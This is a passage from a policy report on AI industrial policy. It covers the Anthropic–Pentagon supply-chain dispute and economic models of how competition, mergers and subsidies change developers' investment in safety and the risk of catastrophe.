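The courts have disagreed. In August a federal court in California found that a designation made under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's other designation by two votes to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse thought a rehearing likely, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive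 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

Anthropic was financially able to refuse, as its revenue grew by nearly half between the second and third quarters of 2026 while the dispute continued. A champion that gets its chips, its capital and many of its customers from one government would find refusal much harder, so its use restrictions would protect the public only as long as that government agreed with them. This weakens the argument that a developer under domestic law is easier to control safely, because the law lets a government demand either caution or the removal of safeguards.

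Grogan concludes instead that governments should prefer open-weight models, because no supplier can withdraw them. But the developer can no longer enforce any limit on how they are used. If armed forces buy only open-weight models, a developer that insists on restrictions will lose those sales to one that doesn't.

### Options for smaller countries

In an analysis that an Austrian research institute produced with the country's defence ministry, Späth argues that no state besides the United States and China can realistically control every stage of AI production. He therefore recommends that smaller states choose whom to depend on and negotiate the terms, which he calls "managed dependency". He thinks they can get good enough AI without a frontier developer of their own, because open models catch up within months. Bae disagrees and thinks the gap between countries with and without frontier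 AI could become far wider. Even a delay of a few months could matter a great deal to a power company if attackers get a better model first, though it matters little to a tax office.

Several countries could share the cost of a developer. Suppose ten countries each value a frontier model at $1.5 billion a year and split the $10 billion annual cost of staying at the frontier equally. Together they gain $5 billion a year. But if the developer publishes its weights, a country can leave the group, save its $1 billion contribution and still use the model, as long as the others keep paying. Limiting access to members would prevent this, but the members would then have to agree who may use the model and for what. They would also have to agree where to put the data centres and jobs. European governments have sustained Airbus as a joint producer for decades, but its aircraft stay competitive for far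 longer than an AI model does. However, a shared developer might resist pressure better than a national one, because no single government could remove its safeguards.

Running an open-weight model on public computers is much cheaper than the frontier project. Korean officials expect the 250 billion won (about $185 million) for "AI for Everyone" to cover the rent of roughly 2,000 B200 chips and serve 10 million users a day. That is less than $20 per daily user a year. The public investment planned for the frontier project is 19 times the "AI for Everyone" budget. Heavy use by companies would cost more than the general public service in this estimate. Public computing is useful even if the open models fall behind, because universities and companies can use it for other work and the government can run rented foreign models on it, if their developers allow it.

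A country can instead specialise in something that frontier developers need. The Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan has TSMC, and South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-speed memory used with AI chips. These companies earn money whichever developer wins, and a country that supplies an essential part can bargain if others threaten to cut it off. But such positions take decades to build, and few are open to newcomers. They also attract foreign pressure. The Dutch government, urged on by the US government, has never allowed ASML to sell its most advanced machines to China.

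## Do fewer developers invest more in safety?

A government that backs a national champion or approves a merger may leave the market with fewer developers. Most economic models of an AI race imply that the remaining developers would take more care. A few imply the opposite because they make different assumptions about who bears the risk.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The enmity e runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind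 who wins, to 1, when a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more capability matters for winning compared with skipping precautions.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anybody is, including itself. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/μ. Against this, it adds ε to the risk of disaster if it wins, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

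s = μ/(en)

The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With μ and e both at 1, it is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. Halving the enmity, e, reduces the risk to zero for two teams but only to 60 per cent for five. More teams are more dangerous because a team's own carelessness can cause a disaster only if that team wins. Extra rivals make each team less likely to win, while the gain from cutting corners stays the same.

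The result depends on what teams know about each other's capability. If each team knows only its own, weak teams take risks and strong ones can be careful. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on Δ, its lead over the runner-up. To overtake, the runner-up would have to accept a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. It prefers to let the leader win as long as the leader's safety level is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e. The next table shows the probability of disaster when e is 0.5, calculated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

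| What teams know | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

The danger is always lowest when teams know neither their own skill nor their rivals'. Compared with knowing only their own skill, knowing their rivals' as well lowers the danger when skill matters little and raises it when skill matters a lot. Five teams are safer than two in one case, when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own. The winner then takes risks only if it is weak, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two.

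Frontier developers can follow one another's progress on public benchmarks, although they know less about unreleased models. That puts them closer to the last row of the table, where adding teams always increases the danger. But the race in this model ends with the first success, whereas real developers keep competing after one of them succeeds.

### Dividing the same resources among more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the danger but delays arrival. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, so AGI tends to arrive sooner and be more dangerous.

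In a simple model, adding firms strengthens each one's incentive to move resources from safety to speed. Suppose an industry spends 50 units of resources on safety and 50 on speed, and each firm's chance of being first equals its share of the spending on speed. A single firm is certain to be first, so it gains nothing by moving a unit from safety to speed. With two equal firms, a firm that moves one unit raises its chance of being first by about 1 percentage point. With four, it gains about 1.5 points. Each firm also has less reason to make its own system safe when there are four firms instead of two, because the chance that its system will be first falls from a half to a quarter.

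Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size, above which firms race even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose the first firm to succeed gains 100 if there is no catastrophe, every firm loses 60 if there is one, and the chance of catastrophe is 30 per cent. With three equal firms, each expects to gain 23.3 and lose 18, for a net gain of 5.3. With four, each expects to gain 17.5 and lose 18, so all of them would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that withdraws while the others continue gives up the 17.5 and still expects to lose 18. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

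*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different method that values the option to wait before investing. It describes a "suicide region" in which competition drives firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible despite expected losses. The agreement makes the mechanism more credible, but regulators cannot use either model to determine whether the critical number for real AI developers is three or thirty.

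The shift towards speed follows from the assumption that total resources are fixed, but a new developer may bring its own money and chips. Suppose two firms with 50 units of resources each spend 40 per cent on safety, or 40 units in total. If a third firm with 50 units enters and all three cut their safety share to 30 per cent, the total rises to 45 units. But each firm's system then has 15 units of safety work behind it instead of 20, so the larger total protects people only if developers share what they learn.

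### When will a developer accept another month of delay?

Delay is also a safety investment, because it gives researchers time to learn how to control a system before they build a stronger one. Gan (2026) derives how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a developer will agree to wait (*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*). The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses the best human experts in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. It spends 5 per cent of the total on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers.

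The model measures danger as cumulative hazard, H, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). The condition for delay uses five other quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value with three developers |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of developers | 3 |
| V | Hazard removed if every developer takes one month longer | Depends on their speed |
| r | Monthly discount rate, the cost of receiving profits a month later | 0.25% |
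| κ | Advantage of arriving early: a month's lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ | 0.075 |
| π | Share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner as a prize | 0.5 |

Suppose that one developer takes a month longer and the others do not. Its system accounts for 1/N of the industry's hazard, so the delay removes V/N. Waiting costs the developer a fraction r of its expected value. It also loses ground in the contest. If all developers start with equal odds of 1/N, the delay lowers its chance of winning by κ(N − 1)/N². The prize is Nπ times what the developer expects to receive in total, so this costs it a further fraction κ(N − 1)π/N of its expected value. It therefore accepts the delay only if

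V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying by N gives

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Under a common rule that limits every developer equally, they all take the extra month together. The delay then removes all of V and changes nobody's odds, so it is worthwhile if V ≥ r.

With three developers, a racing developer's condition for delay is 0.25 + 0.50 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent a month. The 0.25 is the loss from waiting, which also applies under a common rule. The 0.50 is the hazard externality, because each developer ignores the protection its delay gives the other two. The 7.5 comes from the contest for the prize. A racing developer therefore requires 33 times as much safety from a month of delay as a common rule would. If the probability of catastrophe were 75 per cent, three racing developers would reject a month's delay that lowered it to 73.5 per cent, while a reduction to 74.9 per cent would be enough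 under a common rule.

More developers raise this hurdle. Gan works out how fast they would go in each case and what the probability of catastrophe would be.

| | Hazard a month must remove | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
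| Four developers | 10.6% | 95% (the maximum) | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These are scenarios, not forecasts. Gan takes the 75 per cent from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, and chose κ so that three developers would race at the speed that judgement assumes. The row for three developers is therefore an input, and the model's result is the difference between the rows. The 0.06 per cent is hard to take literally, because it would mean stopping nearly all capability research for years, and Gan's model leaves out the revenue that better AI systems would bring in during that time.

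Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 per cent probability of catastrophe for three racing developers. A month of delay must then remove 1.7 per cent of hazard, about seven times what a common rule requires. By the same formula, the figure would be about 1.1 per cent for two developers and 2.3 per cent for four. Developers still race harder when there are more of them, but racing adds less risk, since a common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

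The lower hazard also changes the main reason for racing from the contest for the prize to the hazard externality. In the 75 per cent scenario, removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and a common rule. Removing it after the hazard externality closes only 39 per cent, so the contest's average share is 65 per cent. In the 25 per cent scenario, its average share falls to 44 per cent.

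The value of an early lead, κ, can matter as much as the number of developers. If κ were halved, the probability of catastrophe with three developers would be 49 per cent, slightly lower than with two developers at the original κ. Followers who catch up within months and customers who switch easily both suggest a low κ. If AI research accelerates, a lead of the same length would become more valuable, raising κ.

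### Does each new developer add danger of its own?

In the results above, four developers working at a given pace create no more total hazard than two working at the same pace. That would be reasonable if the danger depended on what the whole industry does. But if any one system could cause a catastrophe alone, each new developer would add to the total hazard.

Gan also considers this second case, giving each developer a fixed hazard equal to one-third of the original industry's. A racing developer then accepts another month only if

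V ≥ 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N) × Π/(Π + NB)

Here Π is the prize and B is the value each developer keeps whether or not it wins. In his scenario, Π is three times B. The table compares what a month of delay must remove under the two assumptions.

| Developers | Industry's hazard fixed | Each developer's hazard fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 7.5% |

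When each developer's hazard is fixed, the pressure to race peaks at three developers and then eases. The share of its own hazard that a developer takes into account no longer falls as the industry grows, and the prize becomes a smaller part of the developers' worth. Even so, in the cases Gan calculated, total risk rises with each added developer from one to five because more systems can go wrong.

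Every developer in both versions has its own computing, so neither version describes a merger, in which developers would pool theirs. In Gan's model, speed at a given capability rises with the square root of research computing, so a merged developer with twice the computing would advance 41 per cent faster if it devoted the same share of it to research. A merger makes the race safer only if the merged developer uses its freedom from competition to slow down.

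### Why two rivals might be the worst number

A year before the fixed-resources model appeared, one of its three authors had reached the opposite conclusion about adding competitors. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, lets each developer decide how tightly to restrict its AI. A less restricted AI is a stronger competitor. A catastrophe occurs if the least restricted AI passes a threshold that nobody knows in advance, and it costs every developer 1. Otherwise one developer wins a prize worth v to it, and α measures how strongly the contest favours the strongest AI. In his worked example, the probability of catastrophe is

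1 / [1 + (N²/(N − 1)) × (1 + v/N)/(αv)]

The table gives the results when developers value the prize at a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe (v = 0.1).

| Developers | Moderate advantage to the strongest (α = 3) | Large advantage (α = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

In Polborn's model, a single developer has no rival to beat and stays within the limits it knows to be safe. The risk is highest with two developers and falls with each additional one, because a slightly stronger AI becomes less likely to decide who wins. The harm to a developer from its own recklessness hardly changes, since "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die". In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, each extra rival makes a team's own carelessness less likely to matter, which is enough to make additional competitors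 increase the risk.

The result holds only if the newcomers are no more reckless than the developers already there. In Polborn's model, every developer ends up matching the least cautious one, because restraint weakens a developer's own AI without making anybody safer. If α is 3 and two developers with v at 0.1 are joined by a third that values the prize three times as much, the risk rises from 6.7 to 15 per cent. The table shows the best outcome the developers can sustain, but if each expects the others to drop all restrictions, its best reply is always to drop its own, however many developers there are.

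### Releasing first or waiting for a rival's mistakes

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two developers that can release a model immediately or test it first. In a simple version with two periods, the market is worth $1 billion a period if the models are safe. There is a 20 per cent chance that the two models share a flaw. Releasing flawed models would cost the industry $4.2 billion in liability, after which the developers would withdraw them. One period of testing would always reveal the flaw.

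A developer that releases alone in the first period expects to lose $40 million in that period. But it would keep 70 per cent of the later market instead of half, which is worth an extra $160 million, so it releases early. Its rival reasons the same way. If both release early, each still has half the market, and each expects to be $20 million worse off than if both had tested. A monopolist would have waited, because it would have no rival to lose market share to.

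A rival can also lead a developer to delay its release. If testing is unreliable and the two models are similar, a developer can learn more by watching what happens when its competitor releases. Each may then wait for the other to release first. Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry" because the two firms would make more money if both released. The delay could still benefit the public if the possible harm were much larger than the developers' liability.

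In this analysis, a premature race is most likely when the technology is probably safe. As the danger increases, each developer begins to wait for the other to release first, and eventually neither releases in the first period. This is reassuring only for harm that ends when a developer withdraws its model, because learning from a rival's mistake would come too late if the harm were irreversible.

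### Will customers and insurers pay for safety?

Customers will pay for some kinds of safety, which the race models treat mainly as something that slows a developer down. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), people chose between hypothetical subscriptions to AI assistants. They would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their data out of training. Participants in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) bid, on average, about as much for a guarantee against data leaks as theory suggested it was worth to them, and those who used the AI tool bid more. However, the guarantee removed all risk of a leak, which few real safety labels can offer.

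Competition lets customers act on these preferences. If one assistant leaks private conversations, customers can switch to another, while a monopolist's customers have to put up with the leaks or stop using AI.

Business customers also want safer models, because they pay for the models' mistakes. In Tsoy's travel-agency model, described earlier, an agency that makes fewer costly errors can take customers from its competitors. For two agencies with moderately similar services, this makes the incentive to invest in safety a third stronger than would maximise the industry's profits. But competition also reduces each agency's earnings, and its incentive is about 15 per cent weaker than if the two served separate markets. Tsoy's model has only one AI supplier, so its results are better evidence about competition among companies that use AI than among those that develop it.

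Insurance can add to the reward for safety. If a developer lowers its expected claims by $10 million, an insurer that can measure the improvement should be willing to lower its premium by about that much. But a policy pays only up to a limit. If a developer had $1 billion of cover and a catastrophe did $100 billion of damage, the insurer would pay for only 1 per cent of it, and the premium would reflect at most that share.

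*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that fierce competition should lead developers to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, because a safer model is often a better product. But it also argues that frontier developers neglect research into catastrophic risks, and cites reports of leading companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have less reason to prevent harm that is delayed, widely spread or hard to trace. Customers can leave a developer after a bad answer, but they may never learn which model helped someone carry out a cyberattack.

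Demand for safety is therefore a good argument for competition when buyers would suffer the harm themselves and can recognise a safer product. It barely applies to the catastrophes in the race models.

### The dangers of a single developer

A monopolist may release a dangerous model even without pressure from rivals. Suppose a safe model would earn its developer $1 billion in profit and give its customers another $1 billion in benefits. An unsafe one would do $20 billion of harm, of which the developer would have to pay $2 billion. If the model has a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe, the developer's expected gain from releasing it is $400 million, but the expected loss to society as a whole is $2.4 billion. Choi and colleagues show that a monopolist makes the right decision when its liability equals the total harm divided by 1 + C, where C is the customers' benefit per dollar of profit.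 In this example, that liability is $10 billion, five times what the developer would pay.

A regulator would also find it harder to judge a single developer. If one company's model gives dangerous instructions in 3 per cent of tests and another's in 1 per cent, the regulator knows that 1 per cent is achievable. The economist Andrei Shleifer called the use of such comparisons yardstick competition. A sole developer can claim that nobody could do better, and the regulator may have to rely on that developer for information and much of the expertise needed to assess it. A government that depends on the developer's models will also hesitate to block their sale.

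Korinek and Vipra argue that if AI could do any intellectual work and a few companies controlled it, the result would probably be an "unprecedented accumulation of power" in social and political life as well as in the economy. Even a very careful monopolist would pose this danger. The race models omit it because they include only disasters caused by the technology.

One dominant model could also spread a single flaw through the whole economy. Adding a second developer reduces this risk less than one might expect, because developers use similar methods and may make the same mistakes. If each developer's model has a 10 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw, the formulas that Choi and colleagues use for related risks give the following probabilities.

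| | One developer | Two developers, unrelated flaws | Two developers, partly related flaws (correlation 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model has a flaw | 10% | 1% | 5.5% |
| At least one model has a flaw | 10% | 19% | 14.5% |

The best number of developers depends on which kind of failure one fears most. The first row matters more for a hospital that could switch to a working model, so a second developer is valuable to it. But if one uncontrolled system is enough to cause a catastrophe, a second developer adds to the danger, and the second row matters more.

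### Do higher profits pay for more safety?

With fewer competitors, a developer can charge more and could spend the extra profit on safety. This might help a company that is short of money and would otherwise skip tests to survive. But a profitable developer doesn't have to spend the money that way. In the example near the start, a delay cost a developer $100 million and saved it $60 million in lawsuits and lost customers. The delay would still lose the developer $40 million if it had $10 billion in the bank. It would delay only if it valued other people's safety for its own sake or a regulator required it to.

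The prospect of rents can also make developers less careful before anyone has earned them. In Gan's model with three developers, the probability of catastrophe is 49 per cent when the winner's share π is 0.25, 75 per cent when it is 0.5, and 81 per cent when it is 0.75. If developers expect the market to end up with one very profitable firm, they have more reason to hurry while several are still competing.

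Rents that a developer keeps even if it doesn't win have the opposite effect. If the guaranteed value for each of the three developers tripled while the prize stayed the same, π would fall to 0.25. In this model, three developers with secure, profitable businesses would then be about as safe as two developers at the original values.

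## How do subsidies change what developers spend on safety?

A government usually subsidises a developer to help it sell more or overtake a foreign rival. If AI models endanger people who neither make nor buy them, the subsidy affects those people too. The size of this effect depends on how much the developer's output rises and how much of the money it spends on safety.

### Adding outside harm to the subsidy race

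In the two-country example, the $2.40 subsidies raised total output from 8 million to 9.6 million units. This increased the world's total gain by $5.12 million, or $3.20 per extra unit. The subsidy race therefore makes the world worse off if each unit causes more than $3.20 of expected harm to other people.

| Outside harm per unit | World's gain without subsidies ($m) | World's gain with both subsidies ($m) | Best total output (m) |
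|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 64.0 | 69.1 | 12.0 |
| $2.00 | 48.0 | 49.9 | 10.0 |
| $3.20 | 38.4 | 38.4 | 8.8 |
| $4.00 | 32.0 | 30.7 | 8.0 |

When each unit causes $4 of harm, the best output is exactly what the two firms produce without subsidies. Their market power happens to reduce output as much as a tax on the harm would, and subsidies reverse part of that reduction. The cost of raising taxes makes the subsidy race harder to justify. If each dollar of revenue costs $1.17 to raise, the race is a net loss once each unit causes about 75 cents of harm.

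Governments may subsidise anyway, because each has reason to count only the harm to its own citizens. If each producing country bears half of the $4 harm, both governments pay $1.20 a unit, although the world would be better off if neither paid. If all the harm falls on other countries, both pay the full $2.40.

This static example assumes that harm is proportional to output and leaves out safety choices. Answering one more cooking question adds almost nothing to the danger from AI, while training a more capable model may add a great deal before anyone buys it. Developers can also use a subsidy to make their models safer.

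### When cheaper computing raises the risk

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. If a developer uses X for performance and Y for safety, its performance p and safety s are

p = BX^β and s = AY^α/p^θ

Safety, s, is the odds against a developer causing a disaster, so s = 19 means a 95 per cent chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the developer's safety and performance work is, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing. θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Each developer's chance of winning a fixed prize equals its share of total performance, and every developer loses if any of them causes a disaster.

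When the developers are identical, cheaper computing makes everyone less safe if θ is greater than α/β, and safer if θ is smaller. For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5 and each developer gets four times as much computing, divided between safety and performance as before. Performance doubles, and the extra safety work alone would double the odds of avoiding a disaster. If θ is 0.5, the higher performance cancels only part of that gain, and the odds rise by 41 per cent. If θ is 2, the higher performance divides the doubled odds by four, leaving them at half their original level. Developers can respond by moving more computing into safety, but competition limits how much they move.

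A subsidy that lowers the price of computing for everyone therefore helps only if θ is low. Jensen and colleagues give little evidence on the size of θ. They cite a finding that helpful and harmless language models improve at similar rates as the models grow, which is evidence about α and β more than about θ. They checked their results numerically for many combinations of values but did not prove them, so exceptions may exist.

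In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the effect of a subsidy on safety depends on the number of firms. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They can also make it safer if the number of firms is below the critical market size, which lay between three and four in the earlier example, because firms use some of the resources for safety. Above that size, more resources raise the risk of catastrophe. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, according to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026).

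A subsidy open to any domestic firm could defeat that plan. If it attracts a fourth firm to a market of three, it may make the race more dangerous, even though the same money would have made a race between three firms safer. Even when the risk of catastrophe falls, AGI arrives earlier and governments have less time to prepare, a drawback that the risk figure does not include.

### Subsidising only one developer

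According to Jensen and colleagues, a large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants. Once its rivals have no realistic chance of winning, the favoured developer can spend its subsidised computing on safety. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely, because the rivals are still close enough to compete.

This resembles Krugman's aircraft example, in which a subsidy paid off by keeping the rival out. It has the same weakness, since a foreign government can subsidise the rival too. If both governments cut the price of computing by the same amount, neither developer gains an advantage, and the result again depends on θ. Jensen and colleagues also assume that a better model raises a developer's chance of winning but not the size of the prize. Customers pay more for better AI even when the developer has no competitor, so a dominant developer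 might keep pushing for performance.

A government that can afford only a moderate subsidy has to choose which developer to support. If any developer can cause a disaster and safety becomes much harder as performance rises, supporting the more productive developer is safer than supporting its rival. A wider lead puts less pressure on the leader, whereas supporting the rival makes the race closer and leads both to neglect safety. But Jensen and colleagues found that paying no subsidy was safer still in this case. If safety becomes only a little harder as performance rises, it is better to support the less productive developer, which might otherwise neglect safety to keep up.

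Supporting the more cautious developer can backfire. Jensen and colleagues consider a developer that correctly judges how hard safety is and a rival that underestimates the difficulty. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival is far too optimistic, the government should support the realistic developer. If their beliefs differ less, supporting the optimist can be safer.

The same can happen when one developer fears a disaster more than the other. Subsidizing the more fearful developer puts pressure on the less fearful one, which responds by neglecting safety. Subsidizing the less fearful developer relieves that pressure, and its more fearful rival gives up less safety to keep up. This argument does not apply to a developer that cares only about safety, because it would not race for performance.

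### Races between states

In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model two states racing to use a dangerous technology for strategic advantage. Each can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker one that it understands better, or wait and learn. Both states would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster, but the more hostile they are, the worse it is to lose.

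Helping a laggard catch up can raise or lower the danger. If hostility is moderate, or the laggard's technology is unlikely to work, the laggard waits and a wide gap is safer. If hostility is high and its technology works fairly well, the laggard takes the risk of using a version it barely understands. Catching up then lowers the danger, because the laggard can get the same performance from a version it understands better. A subsidy may therefore be most dangerous when it gives a hopeless laggard a chance of winning but leaves it well behind.

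States may also respond to safer technology by taking more risks, which is called risk compensation. In one example with low hostility, Stafford and colleagues found that both states always used the most powerful version of the technology they had if each use had less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard held back. Above 20 per cent, both waited, and if the laggard caught up they used a weaker, safer version. Research that lowered the danger from 21 to 16 per cent could raise the overall risk, because both states would then use the technology. Very hostile states would be more likely to use it anyway, so safety research reduces the risk more reliably when hostility is high.

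The risks states take also depend on what they know about each other's capabilities. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the model of Armstrong and colleagues by allowing luck to affect who wins. It calls a race decisive if a small lead in performance almost guarantees victory. In less decisive races, openness about capabilities is safer than secrecy, because a weak state that knows it is far behind has little reason to take risks. In very decisive races, openness is more dangerous, because two states that know they are close will cut corners on safety to get ahead.

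The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961, when it learned of its mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Governments that conceal their AI subsidies could cause similar mistakes.

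A race is also more dangerous if the loser's technology can cause a disaster. Suppose that hostility is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 and neither state knows its own capability. The formula of Emery-Xu and colleagues then implies that both states choose 45 per cent less safety when winner and loser contribute equally to the danger than when only the winner does. This is because part of each state's safety effort only makes a rival's victory safer, which the state barely values. Governments therefore have a reason not to keep a distant second developer in the race with public money, unless they also make it careful.

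### Deploying before a rival can

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* shows how the size of a catastrophe can drop out of a state's decision to deploy AGI. Let V be the value of a safe AGI, I the cost of deploying it, q the chance that it is safe, and D each state's loss if it isn't. If the follower gets a share S of the value, the two states can expect

Leader: (1 − S)qV − (1 − q)D − I

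Follower: SqV − (1 − q)D

The expected loss (1 − q)D is the same for both, so it doesn't affect which position a state prefers. Leading is better as soon as V exceeds

I/[(1 − 2S)q]

If deploying AGI costs $10 billion, it has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and the state that deploys second gains nothing, each state wants to deploy first once AGI is worth more than $12.5 billion. If unsafe AGI would cause a state $1 trillion in losses (D), a state with no rival would wait until AGI was worth more than $262.5 billion.

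A subsidy that halves the cost of deployment lowers the racing threshold to $6.25 billion. Safety research that raises q to 90 per cent lowers the threshold only to $11.1 billion and halves the chance of catastrophe. Giving the follower a quarter of the value raises the threshold to $25 billion.

A government's confidence in its own developer can be as dangerous as a subsidy. If each government believes its own AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 79.5 per cent chance, the threshold again falls to $6.25 billion. The larger the possible catastrophe, the more this belief speeds up deployment. Governments that justify a national champion by claiming that foreign developers are less careful may therefore speed up the race, especially if both sides make the same claim.

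This argument's weak point is its assumption that when one state waits, the other deploys, with the same danger to both. If both might wait, the size of the catastrophe matters again. *Strategic Preemption* contrasts its result with a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found that two states could sustain cooperation before a race began if the cost of misaligned AI exceeded the advantage of being first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead states to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. Its model considers the states' capability gap, the winner's advantage, the cost of uncontrolled AI and uncertainty about the technology. The preemption model is therefore a better fit for a government that expects its rival to deploy soon than for one still deciding whether to enter a race.

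### General subsidies, safety subsidies and larger prizes

The next table compares different kinds of support using the equations of Jensen and colleagues. Two identical developers each begin with a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, which would cost each of them as much as the prize is worth. α and β are both 0.5, and each policy applies to both developers. The values are illustrative.

| Policy | Risk of disaster if safety gets slightly harder with performance (θ = 0.5) | Risk of disaster if safety gets much harder (θ = 2) |
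|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| All computing at half price | 8.8% | 10.8% |
| Safety computing at half price | 7.9% | 8.7% |
| Prize twice as large | 10.0% | 13.9% |

Risk can rise even when developers spend more on safety. When θ is 2, the general subsidy leads each developer to use 2.2 times as much computing for safety and 1.7 times as much for performance. The risk still rises because the better models are so much harder to make safe. A government that looked only at safety budgets would wrongly conclude that the subsidy had worked.

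Halving the price of safety computing lowers the risk in both columns. But when θ is 2, developers also use 18 per cent more computing for performance because safety is cheaper. This mild form of risk compensation offsets part of the benefit in this example.

Whether a safety subsidy increases safety spending also depends on its design. Suppose a developer already plans to spend $500 million on safety, and the government gives it $300 million that it may spend only on safety. The developer can cut its own contribution to $200 million, leave total safety spending unchanged and use the $300 million it saves for capability research. The government can avoid this by paying half the cost of additional safety work, if an auditor can establish what the developer would have spent anyway. That is difficult when the developer can easily move computing between uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation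 of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) points out that Anthropic describes its own computing as "a single, fungible pool". Safety research can also advance capability, so a subsidy may speed up capability progress even if the developer spends all of it on additional safety work.

Even when subsidies reach safety research, they may not slow the race. In Gan's racing scenario, raising every developer's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of computing lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 per cent. The probability is 4.1 per cent when developers coordinate their speed. One reason the larger safety share doesn't reduce the risk further is that Gan assumes safety research has diminishing returns. He also assumes that half of normal safety progress needs no dedicated computing, so quadrupling the safety share makes progress only 1.5 times as fast.

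*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) likewise finds that rapid safety progress does not necessarily end a race. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI and face a risk of disaster whenever the leading model gets ahead of safety knowledge. Racing remains an equilibrium even if safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI.

Moving computing from capability research to safety also slows capability progress, which leaves more time for safety work but makes customers wait longer for better models. A subsidy that leaves capability research intact does not provide this extra time. In Gan's baseline, taking safety computing from capability research sacrifices less than taking it from customer services once capability research uses more than about 64 per cent of a developer's computing. He cites one frontier company's accounts for 2026,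 in which at least 73 per cent of computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.

For smaller harms that customers notice, subsidies look better. Tsoy finds that they raise both safety investment and profits, though taxpayers pay for them. Fines also raise safety investment and need no public money, but they reduce profits and could slow AI adoption.

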